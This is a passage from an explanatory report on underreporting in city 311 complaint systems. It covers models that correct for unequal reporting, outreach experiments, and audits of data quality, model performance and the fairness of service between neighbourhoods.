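| Abandoned properties | 0.416 | 0.544 | 0.453 | 0.497 |
| Unsanitary conditions | 0.376 | 0.398 | 0.409 | 0.449 |

The model's error was 6% to 8% smaller than that of the strongest alternative for each problem. The headline improvement of 33% for parking was over the flood model, which was designed to decide whether a tract is flooded rather than to count parked cars. Training on all three problems together cut the error by 16% to 20% compared with training on one.

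What the model learned about reporting from some problems carried over only partly to others. When Zhou and colleagues applied the shared part of the model, trained on two problems, to the third without further training, the errors rose to between 0.77 and 0.90. When they retrained the rest of the model on the third problem, the errors fell below those of a model trained on that problem alone. The New York model works differently, but these results are a reason for caution about its third case, which borrows coefficients for problems that nobody has inspected. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, borrowing succeeded only with local records of the problem itself.

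Those records are also the weakest part of the study. It treats the number of tickets as the true number of parking violations, but ticket counts depend on where officers patrol. For unsanitary conditions, it uses the number of cases in the city's administrative court, and for abandoned properties, the number of buildings on Newark's own list. Officials may have opened some of these cases because a resident complained. A model that reproduces the records perfectly would then also reproduce part of the reporting gap.

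When Zhou and colleagues estimated parking violations without using the reports, the error rose from 0.30 to 0.58, so the reports predicted tickets well. In the New York study, reports barely predicted ratings from inspections that complaints hadn't prompted. This difference may arise because the studies cover different problems, but it could also mean that tickets follow complaints more closely than they follow illegal parking.

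### Race and income as inputs

The models for floods, inspections and tickets all use race and income to estimate reporting. If a city acted on them, the racial make-up of a tract could affect how soon an inspector arrived.

Using race in the correction carries a legal risk in the United States. The Constitution's Equal Protection Clause requires a government that classifies people by race to have a compelling reason and to use race no more than necessary. Courts apply this test even when the aim is to help a disadvantaged group, as the Supreme Court did in 2023 when it ruled against race-conscious university admissions. Courts review classifications by income much less strictly, and a city can usually favour poorer areas if it has a rational reason. It is less clear how a court would treat a model that uses the racial make-up of a tract, rather than any individual's race, to estimate the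 number of unreported floods.

Supporters can reply that the correction favours nobody, because it aims to give equally flooded streets the same chance of inspection. Leaving race out isn't neutral, since the flood model that assumed equal reporting everywhere picked areas with fewer non-white residents. This is a strong ethical argument but a weaker legal one, because a court would also ask whether the city could have corrected the gap without using race.

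Developers can often correct a model for unequal reporting. *Winning the Rat Race*, by Pasquino and Lioutikova, describes the Boston rodent model presented by MIT Sloan. Its developers measured reporting directly. Boston has a record of broken sidewalks that doesn't depend on complaints, so they calculated the share of broken sidewalks in each tract that residents had reported. They then used this share when choosing places to treat as free of rats in the training data.

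Suppose two tracts each have 100 infested sites and 100 clean ones, but the city's records include 50 of the infested sites in the first tract and only five in the second. If the developers added 50 assumed clean sites to each, the first tract would look 50% infested and the second 9%. Boston's method adds them in proportion to reporting, so the second tract gets only five and both look 50% infested. The model is then less likely to associate the features of areas with few reports with an absence of rats. It identified 102 high-risk areas where nobody had reported rats.

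This approach assumes that people report rats about as readily as broken sidewalks. Pasquino and Lioutikova chose sidewalks because they considered them a similar inconvenience, but fewer people see a rat in an alley than a cracked slab on a main road. Even so, an imperfect measurement of what a tract's residents do is easier to defend than an inference from their race.

Correcting by group average is also unfair to some places. A low-income tract may have a tenants' association that reports problems more often than similar tracts do. If a model assigns it their 10% reporting probability when the real figure is 40%, the model will estimate four times the true number of problems, and inspectors will make visits there that another area needed more. Without any correction, the model will underestimate problems in tracts that report little. Measuring each tract separately reduces both errors,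 but it requires inspections, which cost money.

The evidence is also too unstable to support any fixed adjustment by race or income. Balachandar and colleagues found that richer and whiter tracts reported more when they modeled each characteristic separately. Both associations reversed when they put all six characteristics into one model, where a one-standard-deviation increase in income was associated with 12% lower odds of a report. Education, age, density and renting more than accounted for the original pattern. The model's predictions use all six together, so the reversal doesn't necessarily harm them, but a city that adjusted for income alone by raising the priority of poor areas could be correcting in the wrong direction. Income also had opposite associations with reporting speed in New York and Chicago.

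People who report diligently may object that a correction punishes them by giving their reports less weight than those from neighbourhoods where few people report. A city can largely avoid this conflict by answering every report as before and using the corrected model only to plan extra inspections. The conflict returns if the same crews do both jobs, because the city then has to decide how much of their time to reserve for areas with few reports.

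A city may also want to help poorer areas first because a broken axle does more harm to a family that can't afford the repair. That is a legitimate political choice, but it is separate from estimating how many potholes go unreported. If officials build it into a reporting correction, residents can't tell whether an area moved up the list because it has more potholes or because the city chose to give it priority.

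### The corrections compared

| Method | Data needed | Main assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide reports by the reporting probability | Reports and a measured probability for each area | The probability is the same on every street in the area | Small errors become large where few people report, and silent streets stay at zero |
| Weight each report by 1/e | Reports, features of each place and a probability for each report | Every report is about a real problem, and the probabilities are right | Probabilities that are too low make problems look far too common |
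| Proxy measurements | Sensor or similar readings alongside the reports | The readings follow conditions but not reporting, and some places have accurate records | Problems that every area underreports stay hidden |
| Flood model | Reports from one event, a map of neighbouring tracts and facts about residents | Problems cluster, and tracts otherwise have the same risk | A real difference in hazard looks like a difference in reporting |
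| Graph neural network | Complaints, facts about residents and scheduled inspections for some types of problem | People report uninspected types much as they report inspected ones | Unreliable predictions for types with no inspections |
| Anti-causal learning | Reports, facts about residents and official records of each type of problem | The official records are accurate, and residents' characteristics affect reporting similarly across problems | The model copies gaps in enforcement |
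| Boston's sampled absences | Rat inspections or violations, and a sidewalk survey | People report rats about as readily as broken sidewalks | The wrong correction where the two differ |

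## Outreach and easier ways to report

Correcting a model for underreporting doesn't change how unequally residents report. A city can also try to narrow that gap by making reporting easier or more worthwhile. The remedy has to fit the cause, since an advertisement won't help a tenant who knows the number but is afraid of the landlord.

| Why people don't report | Remedy | Sign that it works |
|---|---|---|
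| They don't know about 311 | Advertising | First reports from new people and from streets that had none |
| They speak little English | Translation and interpreters | More requests in other languages |
| They fear the landlord or the authorities | Anonymity | More complaints from buildings where inspectors find faults |
| They expect nothing to happen | Visible repairs | People report again after a repair |
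| They distrust the city | Outreach through people they trust | More reports from areas that rarely contacted the city |

A rise in total requests doesn't show that any of this has happened, because the same people may be reporting more.

### Showing people the repair

Until September 2014, people who reported a problem through Boston's app got a short message and a "closed" badge when the city had dealt with it. A new version then let crews add a photo of the finished work, such as a shovelled pavement. *Surfacing the Submerged State* (Buell, Porter and Norton, 2017) followed 21,786 users for 25 months. The study compared each user's requests before and after the first photo, adjusting for changes that affected all users in a given month.

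After the first photo, users made about 0.40 more requests a month, 60% above a baseline of 0.68, and reported 38% more types of problems. The increase lasted 11 months and then became indistinguishable from zero.

The true effect may be smaller, because the city didn't choose at random who saw a photo. Only people who made requests could get one, so someone who had become more active for another reason, such as a bad winter on their street, was more likely to see one. Photos also seem to help only if the city fixes most of what a person reports. The study's coefficients imply that users made fewer requests after seeing a photo if the city had resolved less than about 60% of their requests, although only 3% of those who saw photos were in this group.

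Everyone in the study already used the app, and everyone who saw a photo had got at least one problem fixed. *The Urban Commons* reports that messages about completed work led Boston's users to report more, but not over a wider area. The photos therefore produced more reports from people who were already active, around the same homes. Suppose they raised reporting by 60% in neighbourhoods A and B, and every extra report was about a previously unreported pothole. The probability that a pothole is reported would rise from 10% to 16% in A and from 40% to 64% in B. The city would learn about more potholes in both, but the gap between them would grow from 30 percentage points to 48.

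A study of FixMyStreet, a British website that forwards reports of potholes and broken street lights to local councils, has the same limitation. In *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation*, Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto used 399,364 reports by 154,957 people to see who reported again after a first report. They estimated that 18.2% of people did so within a year if someone marked their first problem as fixed within 35 days, compared with 11.6% otherwise. They left out people who had marked their own problem as fixed, because returning to the site to mark it is a sign of an active user.

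This is a sizeable difference, but councils didn't fix problems at random. People who write clear reports may get faster repairs and also be more likely to report again. The effect was about the same whether or not people had attached a photo to their first report, which Sjoberg and colleagues used as a sign of commitment. Even after a repair, more than four in five people didn't report again that year.

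Better evidence about people who wouldn't have volunteered comes from Kampala, Uganda. Buntaine, Nielson and Skaggs (2019), in *Escaping the Disengagement Dilemma*, recruited residents on the street or through neighbours and local leaders, then texted them questions about rubbish collection. In 2016, about 2,900 people received 15 questions over eight weeks. In randomly chosen zones, the city made weekly plans to act on the reports, and the residents heard by text and phone that their reports were being used.

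| When people joined | Sent a usable report, no response from the city | Sent a usable report, city responded |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | 17.5% | 26.7% |
| June 2016 | 34.4% | 38.8% |

The response had more effect in the group that reported less. Buntaine and colleagues argue that the earlier recruits had been reporting for longer, which gave them more time to learn whether the city responded. The trial can't show whether the clean-ups, the texts or the phone call mattered most. Unlike a typical 311 system, it also prompted people to report and offered a weekly prize of about $10 in phone credit.

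### Flyers, doorsteps and clean-ups

Advertising can reach people who have never used 311, but the published results are limited. O'Brien's *Custodianship and the Maintenance of the Urban Commons* describes a flyer experiment in five sets of three similar areas of Boston. In each set, one area got flyers about its own neighbourhood, one got flyers about Boston as a whole and one got none. The Scholars Strategy Network illustrates the difference with the slogans "Clean up Eagle Hill!" and "Clean up Boston!"

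In four of the five sets of areas, reports of public problems grew most between spring 2011 and spring 2012 in the area with neighbourhood flyers. If the flyers made no difference, there would be a 4.5% chance of that area ranking first in at least four sets. The result fits the finding that people mostly report close to home, but a ranking of 15 areas doesn't show how many reports the flyers added or who made them.

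A larger trial in San Diego should provide more evidence. Schonholzer, Vatter and Wang (2026), in *Information, Service Delivery, and Citizen Engagement*, planned to include 1,500 to 2,000 street segments. On a quarter of them, every home gets a door hanger explaining the city's reporting system. On another quarter, half of the homes get one. The remaining segments get none. The half-covered segments can show whether information spreads between neighbours.

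The researchers also planned to survey about 1,400 households, asking whether they know about the system and why they don't use it. Half would be offered $5 to $20 for a pothole report that the city closes within 60 days. If small payments produce many reports, lack of effort or motivation is probably a bigger barrier than lack of knowledge. The trial was due to end on 30 November 2026, and its registration lists no results. It focuses on single-family homes, so it will provide little evidence about tenants in large buildings.

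Massachusetts paid for towns to adopt a reporting app. *The Urban Commons* found that a larger share of residents reported public problems in towns that promoted the app and in towns whose staff used it more. Towns with enthusiastic staff may also have made repairs faster, so promotion may explain only part of the difference.

In the Clean Sweep programme in Buffalo, New York, city staff and police officers spend a day in two or three low-income blocks, knocking on doors while crews remove rubbish and graffiti and board up empty houses. In *The Effects of a Place-Based Intervention on Resident Reporting of Crime*, Dickens, Greifer and colleagues (2025) compared visited households with similar unvisited ones, in a sample of 77,955. In the 2023 working paper, Dickens and colleagues found that visited households were 9% more likely to report blight, such as rubbish or graffiti, to 311. They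 were also 42% more likely to report drug crime to 911 within five and a half months.

Crews had just cleaned these blocks, so worse conditions probably don't explain the extra blight reports. But the city didn't choose the blocks at random, and they differed so much from the rest of Buffalo that standard methods couldn't find comparable households, so the researchers had to use a newer matching method. They also found no change in overall reporting, and when a study tests many types of call, one or two may rise by chance. If the 9% is right, the gain is modest and would raise a reporting probability from 10% to 10.9%.

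The Bloomberg Harvard City Leadership Initiative's *When Residents Report* (2025) describes focus groups in which some Buffalo residents said the visits had made the city seem worth contacting. This supports the idea that personal contact can reduce distrust. In Kampala, recruiting people through nominations by neighbours or council leaders did not clearly increase reporting. Neither did promising public recognition, though many leaders never made the promised announcement. Nominations did bring in a larger share of women, so they may change who reports without changing how much is reported.

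Boston has community liaisons who help residents deal with the city, but Alper and Eisenson count only about a dozen for 650,000 people, or about one for every 54,000 residents. That is too few for much door-to-door work.

### Translation needs advertising

San José, California, added Spanish and Vietnamese to its 311 platform in 2020. According to the city's *San José Non-English Access and Engagement*, few people used either language until the city advertised the service. Starting in April 2022, it put up posters, mailed postcards and bought online advertisements, focusing on areas with many Spanish or Vietnamese speakers and high scores for disadvantage. Requests in the two languages rose by about 60% between the end of 2021 and the middle of 2022, according to a city summary.

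These requests came from people the service had mostly missed, so San José's result is more relevant to underreporting than a rise in total requests would be. But there was no comparison group, and winter and summer bring different problems. The online advertisements produced 16,890 clicks at 21 cents each, though the city didn't trace how many became requests.

The phone figures are harder to interpret, because San José introduced an automated Spanish-speaking agent in the same period.

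| Calls | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish, answered by staff | 6,322 | 5,065 |
| Spanish, answered by the automated agent | None | 9,859 |
| Vietnamese, answered by staff | 1,478 | 1,803 |

Spanish calls more than doubled in total, while those answered by staff fell by 20%. The total may count some callers twice if the automated agent transferred them to staff, and it also includes anyone who hung up on the agent. The 22% rise in Vietnamese calls is easier to interpret because no automated agent affected it.

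The quality of the translation matters too. In an early test of an off-the-shelf tool, two of three Spanish speakers and five of seven Vietnamese speakers preferred simplified English to the translations, some of which were offensive. The city then trained Google's software on a few thousand local phrases, using Mexican Spanish and the southern Vietnamese dialect that many residents speak. Reviewers rated the result 22% to 51% better than Google's free translation, but it still couldn't handle misspelled words. Current language models handle misspellings much better, so the task would be easier for a city starting now.

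In Uganda, text messages encouraging people to contact their local politicians slightly increased use of a reporting platform. Buntaine and colleagues describe an experiment by Grossman, Michelitch and Santamaria (2017) in which the messages raised the share of people who used the platform at least once in six months from 3.4% to 4.7%.

### What anonymity can and can't do

Anonymity is the obvious remedy for fear of reporting, but trials that test it are hard to find. The researchers in Kampala told every recruit that the city would receive their reports anonymously, so they had no comparison group without anonymity.

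Hiding the caller's name may not be enough to protect a tenant who reports a cold apartment, because the inspector's visit can still reveal who complained. A city could protect the tenant better by having the inspector check several apartments in the building, though each complaint would then take more time.

Anonymity also makes other remedies harder, since the city can't send a photo of the repair to someone who left no contact details. New York's parks department scrambled contact details before analysts saw them, but that approach helps a frightened tenant only if they trust the city with the originals.

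### AI search and automated agents

New York's 311 app now directs users to an AI-powered "Smart Search". *The 311 app has AI now. It kinda sucks* (Donnelly, October 2026) describes an attempt to report a foul smell that firefighters had traced to a sewer backup. Donnelly typed "sewer backup" into the search box, but the search did not find the right option.

One failed search doesn't show how often the AI search fails, and some people also failed to complete requests with the old menus. But if the search works badly for unusual wording or imperfect English, it could widen the reporting gap. The city could test this by randomly assigning users to the AI search or the old menu, then comparing the share of each group that completes a request, by language and neighbourhood.

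Some failures come from the 311 system behind the search tool. In November 2026, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, described calling 311 with a question about a New York identity card (*AI to Amplify Civic Participation*). The agent quickly brought in a Mandarin interpreter but couldn't open a case because 311 had no category for the card, a problem a better chatbot wouldn't have solved. Tang proposes tools that connect residents with the city worker responsible, and online consultations like those Taiwan held on ride-sharing rules.

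These proposals come without results on who would report more. A consultation collects opinions, so it wouldn't replace a count of potholes, and the people who join one may be those who already use 311. San José's call figures show that many people will talk to an automated agent in Spanish, but not whether those callers previously didn't report problems or waited for a member of staff.

AI search can also alter the data without changing what people report. If an update starts sending "bad smell in basement" to sewers instead of air quality, sewer complaints will rise even if no more sewers have backed up. Analysts therefore need to know when the city changes the software as well as when it changes the categories.

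### What a campaign does to the training data

A successful outreach campaign makes the old reporting probabilities wrong. Suppose a campaign doubles the probability that a pothole in A is reported, from 10% to 20%, while the number of potholes stays at 200 in A and 60 in B.

| | Before the campaign | After the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Reports in A | 20 | 40 |
| Reports in B | 24 | 24 |
| A's share of all reports | 45% | 63% |
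| Estimated potholes in A, still assuming 10% | 200 | 400 |
| Estimated potholes in A, using the new 20% | 200 | 200 |

An official could again mistake the rise in complaints for worsening roads. But a city that divides its crews by raw complaints would now do better, because A's share of reports has moved closer to its 77% share of the potholes. A city that corrects for underreporting would do worse if it kept using the old 10% reporting rate for A, because it would estimate that A has 87% of the potholes and send too many crews there.

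Retraining on recent data doesn't fully solve the problem. A model trained on six months before the campaign and six months after would predict about 30 reports a month in A, which matches neither period. The analyst can keep the older data by weighting each report by the inverse of the reporting probability at the time. A report then counts as ten potholes before the campaign and five after it, and both periods give an estimate of 200 potholes a month. The analyst should check the weights regularly, since the effect of a campaign may fade, as it did with Boston's photos.

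If the city links duplicate reports, they can help distinguish better reporting from worse roads as the cause of a rise in complaints. The number of duplicates per open pothole per day should rise if people report more readily, but not if A just has more potholes.

A campaign can also increase reporting more on some streets than on others. In the earlier example, people had already reported 16 of the 20 potholes on A's busy blocks, leaving only four unreported. To double the number of potholes reported in A, at least 16 of the 20 new ones must therefore come from its quiet blocks. If the campaign increases reporting only on the busy blocks, it will add duplicates to the log, and A's reporting probability can't rise above 12%.

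### Logging a campaign and testing it

An analyst can account for a campaign's effect only if someone recorded when and where it happened. San José recorded the dates of each poster delivery, advertisement and mailing, including postcards sent to zip code 95116 in May 2022 and to 95112 the following January. A full log would also include the language, the message, the number of homes reached and any change to the app or the repair service. If staff file requests for residents during doorstep visits, the city should mark those requests separately.

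San José could have learned more from the gap between the two mailings if it had chosen the order at random and kept its other advertising the same in both areas. Random order is the basis of a staggered rollout, in which every area gets the campaign eventually, but at different times. Suppose a city picks 30 neighbourhoods that report little and randomly assigns ten to start in March, ten in June and ten in September. By April, it might see this:

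| | Average reports in February | Average reports in April |
|---|---|---|
| Ten neighbourhoods that started in March | 20 | 36 |
| Twenty still waiting | 20 | 27 |

Comparing reports where the campaign ran (36) with reports where it did not (27) gives the better estimate of its effect, an increase of a third. A simple before-and-after comparison would give 80%, but reports also rose by 35% where there was no campaign, perhaps because winter frost had opened new potholes. When the June group starts, the city should compare it with the September group, not the March group, where the effect may already be fading.

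The city should count separate potholes as well as requests, and record how many reports come from first-time users, are made in other languages, or concern blocks with no reports in the past year. A few scheduled inspections in both groups would show whether road conditions had stayed similar. If the March group also gets faster repairs, the test measures the combined effect of everything that group received, as in Buffalo.

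### Whose job is it to find the problem?

Through outreach, cities ask residents to do unpaid inspection work, and they ask the most of residents with the most problems. In the 2021 version of their study, Buell and colleagues conclude that showing people the government's work encourages them "to do more work themselves". This is efficient for the city, but a family living with mice and a leaking ceiling may reasonably feel that it shouldn't have to do more.

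The objection is strongest for problems that city staff can see. Even after a campaign doubles reporting in A, residents leave 160 potholes unreported, and a scheduled inspection could find them without anyone calling. The objection is weaker for problems inside homes, such as a boiler that fails at night, because only the tenants know about them. For these problems, the city can at least make reporting easier. Alper and Eisenson recommend reviewing important services for needless steps and putting a "check status" button on the home page of Boston's app.

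More reports don't guarantee better services either. *The Challenges of Using Citizen Reporting to Improve Public Services* describes another experiment in Kampala, with 50 citizen reporters in each of 100 neighbourhoods. They sent 23,856 text messages about waste collection, but the piles of waste didn't shrink.

A city therefore needs to plan for the extra repairs before it advertises. If A's reports double, crews will have 20 more potholes to fill each month. If the city doesn't set aside time for them, the queue will grow, and the people it just persuaded to report will learn that reporting doesn't help.

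## Auditing the data, the model and the service that follows

A city can advertise 311, correct its model for unequal reporting and still leave its worst streets unrepaired. To detect this, an auditor has to compare the complaint log with the problems that exist and with the repairs that follow. The auditor should identify duplicate reports before estimating reporting rates, because the estimate is unreliable if three reports of one pothole are counted as three problems.

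| Check | What to compute | Cause for concern | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Locations | Share of requests with a missing, impossible or default address, by area | The share is higher in some areas | Recover the addresses, or give results with and without these requests |
| 2. Duplicates | Share of wrong merges and missed links in a sample checked by hand | Errors are more common in some areas | Relink the reports before counting problems |
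| 3. Categories | Monthly requests of each type | A citywide jump or fall on a single date | Match old categories to new ones, or start the data after the change |
| 4. Closings | Share of randomly chosen closed requests where the problem remains | The share is above a limit set in advance, or higher in some areas | Reopen the requests with their original dates |
| 5. Reporting | Reporting probability or rate for each area and type, with its margin of error | Areas differ by more than chance would explain | Correct the counts and inspect where reporting is low |
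| 6. Model | Problems found per 100 visits to sites the model picks and to random sites | The model does no better than random choice | Stop using it to send inspectors, and retrain it on inspections |
| 7. Service | Each area's share of repairs and of estimated problems | An area gets far fewer repairs than its share of problems | Find the stage where its problems get stuck |

Differences between areas usually matter more than the overall error rate, because errors that are equally common everywhere barely change the ranking of neighbourhoods.

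### Checking the record

Impossible addresses are easier to find than plausible but wrong ones. Tussey and Yan found only 4,374 invalid zip codes, such as 12345 and 99999, among 6.4 million New York requests. In Boston, the 311 app used City Hall as its default location, an error that a count of blank addresses would miss. De Benedictis-Kessner (2023) therefore removed all requests located at City Hall before studying sidewalk repairs in *Where the Sidewalk Ends*.

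Category changes can affect a large part of the data. *Structure of 311 Service Requests as a Signature of Urban Location* (2016) found that only about 70% of New York's requests belonged to categories that existed in all four years it covered.

Closing times need the most care. About 247,000 of the New York requests opened or closed at exactly midnight, and the buildings and sanitation departments accounted for 92% of the midnight closings. Tussey and Yan suspect that software stamps whole batches with the same time. An error of a few hours matters for a one-day target, but hardly for a repair that takes months.

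A few extreme errors can also distort an average. Eight requests to New York's homeless services department had a closing date of 1 January 1900, so each had a duration of about minus 44,600 days. In a category with 10,000 requests, those eight would lower the average response time by 36 days. The median, the middle value when the durations are sorted, would hardly change.

Some requests close because staff have passed them to someone else. In Dallas, each transfer closes the original request and opens a new one with a new deadline. The City of Dallas describes a request about parking-space markings that was transferred four times and took 25 business days. Each of the five requests had a 10-day target, and departments met the target for four of them. Staff finally concluded that the property owner was responsible for the markings.

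About 5% of the requests in the Dallas audit involved a transfer, so transfers wouldn't distort most of the data. But they may cluster in particular services, so an auditor should link the transferred requests and measure from the first request to the last closing. Kansas City, Missouri, has a good rule for the related problem of requests closed when nobody did the work. According to the city, 311 staff review closed requests and reopen these with their original creation date.

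### Testing the model on sites it didn't choose

Once the record is sound, the auditor can estimate reporting separately for each type of complaint, either from duplicate reports, when the problem is public, or from inspections of randomly chosen blocks.

To test the model, the same inspectors should visit two sets of sites in the same weeks, one that the model ranks highly and one drawn at random. The inspectors shouldn't know which set a site belongs to. Washington's field test of its rat model didn't include a random set.

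The auditor should also compare inspection results between areas. Suppose inspectors find potholes on 30% of visits to the lowest-ranked sites on the model's list in one area, and on 10% in another. Sites in the first area then need stronger evidence of a pothole to get on the list, and the city would find more potholes by moving some visits from the second area to the first.

### A short audit of neighbourhoods A and B

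Suppose an auditor examines a month of pothole records for neighbourhoods A and B, each with 1,000 blocks. The log contains 27 requests from A and 41 from B. After removing duplicates and correcting locations, the auditor has 20 potholes in A and 24 in B. Inspectors then visit 200 random blocks in each neighbourhood every few days and track every pothole they find.

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
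| Requests in the log | 27 | 41 |
| Separate potholes after checking | 20 | 24 |
| Median days from report to repair | 4 | 4 |
| Potholes found on 200 random blocks | 40 | 12 |
| Of these, reported and repaired | 4 | 5 |
| Share reported and repaired | 10% | 42% |
| Estimated potholes in the whole neighbourhood | 200 | 60 |

The sample is small, so the share for A could plausibly be from 4% to 23%, and the share for B from 19% to 68%. But if residents of both neighbourhoods were equally likely to report potholes, a difference this large would occur only about 2% of the time. A has an estimated 77% of the potholes but gets 45% of the repairs.

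The auditor also sends inspectors to 100 blocks chosen at random from the model's top 500, and they find nine potholes. On the 400 random blocks, they found 52, or 13 per 100. The model's true success rate could plausibly be between 5% and 16%, so this test can't show that the model is worse than random choice. But the model is very unlikely to be twice as good as random choice, and the city has no reason to use it to direct extra inspections.

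Faster repairs would do little for A, because crews already fill reported potholes as quickly there as in B. The city should schedule inspections in A instead, starting with streets that have few reports, and repeat the audit after a few months.

### Why response times alone mislead

If the auditor had looked only at response times, A and B would have appeared to get equal service. Response time is measured from when someone reports a pothole, so it excludes the 90% of A's potholes that nobody reports.

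Requests that the city never acts on can disappear from it too. Liu and colleagues give figures for 569,340 requests about New York's street trees from 2015 to 2022. Manhattan had the shortest median wait for an inspection, but inspectors never visited 46% of its requests. Liu and Garg (2024), in *Redesigning Service Level Agreements*, propose a measure that counts both the wait and the missing inspections:

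cost = share inspected × median wait + share not inspected × 100 days

They also multiply the cost by the importance of the problem type. The table omits this weighting and shows the formula applied to all tree requests in each borough.

| Borough | Median days to inspection | Share of requests inspected | Cost in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | 2.8 | 54% | 48 |
| Staten Island | 5.2 | 51% | 52 |
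| Queens | 6.0 | 65% | 39 |
| Bronx | 7.9 | 70% | 36 |
| Brooklyn | 8.2 | 67% | 38 |

When a missing inspection is counted as a 100-day wait, Manhattan falls from first place to fourth, and the Bronx rises from fourth to first. With a 20-day wait instead, Manhattan would narrowly come first again. The boroughs also receive different mixes of requests, and inspectors may have skipped mostly minor ones. Even so, an auditor should publish the share of requests that got no response next to the response time.

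The public may not know what a published completion time means. Chicago's 311 website labels the time shown for every type of request as the "average completion time" over the last 12 months. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that this figure is a median of past performance for the 44 most common types and the department's own goal for the rest.

### Do poorer neighbourhoods wait longer?

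Most of the older research found little difference in how quickly cities answer requests from rich and poor areas. Clark, Brudney and colleagues (2019), in *Do Advanced Information Technologies Produce Equitable Government Responses in Coproduction*, studied 311 systems in 15 US cities from 2007 to 2016. They found no systematic bias against poorer residents or minorities. Some cities responded more slowly to these residents' neighbourhoods and others more quickly, but the differences were too small to matter much in practice.

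Governing's *Is 311 Fair?* describes two studies with similar conclusions. In Washington, mostly white areas had the slowest responses at first, but the differences between neighbourhoods almost vanished over a decade. The other study, by Hamel and Holliday, covered more than 6 million calls in seven cities. Los Angeles removed graffiti faster in wealthy areas but dealt with dead animals and street lights faster in less affluent ones.

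The article reports that a 1% rise in neighbourhood income went with a response 0.16 days faster, and treats this as a small effect. If that pattern held at all incomes, a neighbourhood with twice the income of another would wait about 11 days less, which doesn't fit the article's conclusion. The article may have misstated the units, so the figure is poor evidence either way.

In *18 Days in 19142. Four Days in 19103*, Jain found a much larger gap in Philadelphia among about 466,000 requests from 2024 and 2025 that had closing dates. The median wait was 18 days in Elmwood and four in part of Center City. The wait in the typical lower-income zip code was 54% longer than in the typical higher-income one.

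The gap partly reflects differences in what people request. Suppose every neighbourhood waits three days for rubbish collection and 140 days to have an abandoned car removed. If cars make up 20% of requests in one area and 40% in another, the average waits are 30 and 58 days, even though the city treats both areas identically. Jain therefore compared requests of the same type. Poorer areas waited about 150 days for abandoned vehicles, compared with 135 in richer ones (11% longer), and 65 days for broken alley lights, compared with 45 (44% longer). Both differences are smaller than the headline 54%.

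The city told Jain that income doesn't affect service. It pointed to extra services in Center City and said abandoned properties in poorer areas are more complicated to deal with. The extra services might explain slow repairs to alley lights, but the complicated properties can't.

Jain also found that the city took real action on 28% of closed requests in lower-income areas and 50% in higher-income ones. This gap would be more worrying than a longer wait if the requests were comparable, but many may concern things the city can't fix. Jain once reported a dangerous tree on a neighbour's land, and the city had no legal power to remove it.

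The Philadelphia analysis is one blogger's work, and it can't separate unequal treatment from differences in the problems themselves. It also leaves out requests without a closing date, which could make the gap look larger or smaller than it is. Its figures are still a good reason for the city to run its own audit. They don't contradict the result from Clark and colleagues, which covers an earlier decade and is compatible with slower service in poor areas of individual cities.

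### Boston's sidewalks

Measuring the streets themselves is a better way to judge service. Boston scored its sidewalks from 0 to 100 in 2012 and again in 2015, and de Benedictis-Kessner matched 24,527 segments between the two surveys. Sidewalks improved by 1.6 points in neighbourhoods with an above-median share of white residents and deteriorated by 0.9 points in the others. This difference remained after adjusting for the sidewalks' condition in 2012, but a smaller gap by income did not.

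Requests partly offset the racial gap. The study's regression predicts the change in a street's score from its number of 311 requests and the white share of its neighbourhood:

change = −4.1 + 2.2 × R + 8.6 × W − 4.6 × R × W

Here W is the white share, from 0 to 1, and R is the natural logarithm of one plus the number of requests. The table shows the formula's results for two kinds of neighbourhood.

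| Requests about the street | 20% white | 80% white | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.4 | +2.8 | 5.2 |
| Three | −0.5 | +0.8 | 1.4 |

Streets in whiter areas improved without any requests, while those in less white areas caught up only when residents made several. De Benedictis-Kessner estimates from a graph of the data that catching up took three or more requests per street. The regression estimate is between five and six.

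The table doesn't show that requests alone closed the gap. More than half of the narrowing comes from whiter streets doing worse when they had more requests, probably because people complained most where the sidewalk was already breaking up. The same tendency could hide some of the benefit of requests in less white areas. The regression also explains less than 1% of the variation between streets, so it is little use for judging any particular street.

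City workers may have contributed to the inequality. When they go out to answer a request, they often repair other problems nearby and log those themselves. Whiter neighbourhoods averaged 19 such sidewalk records and the others averaged 16. The difference is small, and the averages don't account for how many broken sidewalks each area had.

### Where the time goes in New York

An auditor who finds slow service needs to know which stage is slow. Liu and colleagues divided the time it takes to resolve a New York tree problem into three stages: from the damage to the first report, from the report to the inspection, and from the inspection to the finished repair. They estimated the length of the first stage from duplicate reports.

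For the problems that inspectors rated most dangerous, the whole process took 2 days in Manhattan and 14 in Queens. If every borough had matched the citywide median, repairs would have been about half as fast in Manhattan and about 2.5 times as fast in Queens.

| Borough | Where the delay arises | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | Mostly before the first report, since inspection and repair each take less than a day | Little to gain from faster crews |
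| Brooklyn | Mostly before the first report, since inspection and repair each take about a day | More reports or scheduled inspections |
| Bronx | After the report, which comes quickly | Faster repairs and inspections |
| Queens and Staten Island | Largely after the report | Faster repairs first, then faster inspections |

If the city cut inspection and repair to a day each in the Bronx, Queens and Staten Island, their total delays would be similar to Brooklyn's. To match Manhattan, the other four boroughs would also need earlier reports, or inspectors who find the damage before anyone reports it.

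Inspection and repair times come from the department's records, so they are more reliable than the reporting times. In the earlier example of a hazardous tree, the reporting gap between Manhattan and Queens almost disappeared when the model made no allowance for problems that never get a second report. The case for more outreach therefore depends on that modeling choice, unlike the case for faster repairs in Queens. The figures also cover only problems that somebody reported and the city inspected.

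The parks department was considering three changes in response to the research. It could rank requests by when the damage probably occurred instead of when someone reported it. It could give more inspectors and crews to areas where reports come late. Or it could schedule inspections in areas where residents report little.

The first change is easy to make, but its results depend heavily on the model. Suppose a hazardous tree is reported in Manhattan on Monday and a similar one in Queens on Tuesday. With estimated reporting delays of 2.2 and 4.3 days, by Tuesday the Manhattan tree has been dangerous for about 3.2 days and the Queens tree for 4.3, so Queens goes first. The version of the model without the allowance estimates delays of 12.0 and 12.4 days, which makes the totals 13.0 and 12.4, so Manhattan goes first. A city should try this change only where both versions give the same order.

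### Choosing response-time targets

Many cities publish response-time targets, known as service level agreements. A full target includes a deadline and a success rate. San Francisco, for example, aims to repair potholes within three days 90% of the time. New York has required its agencies to set targets for 311 requests since 2008, and the city must publish them online.

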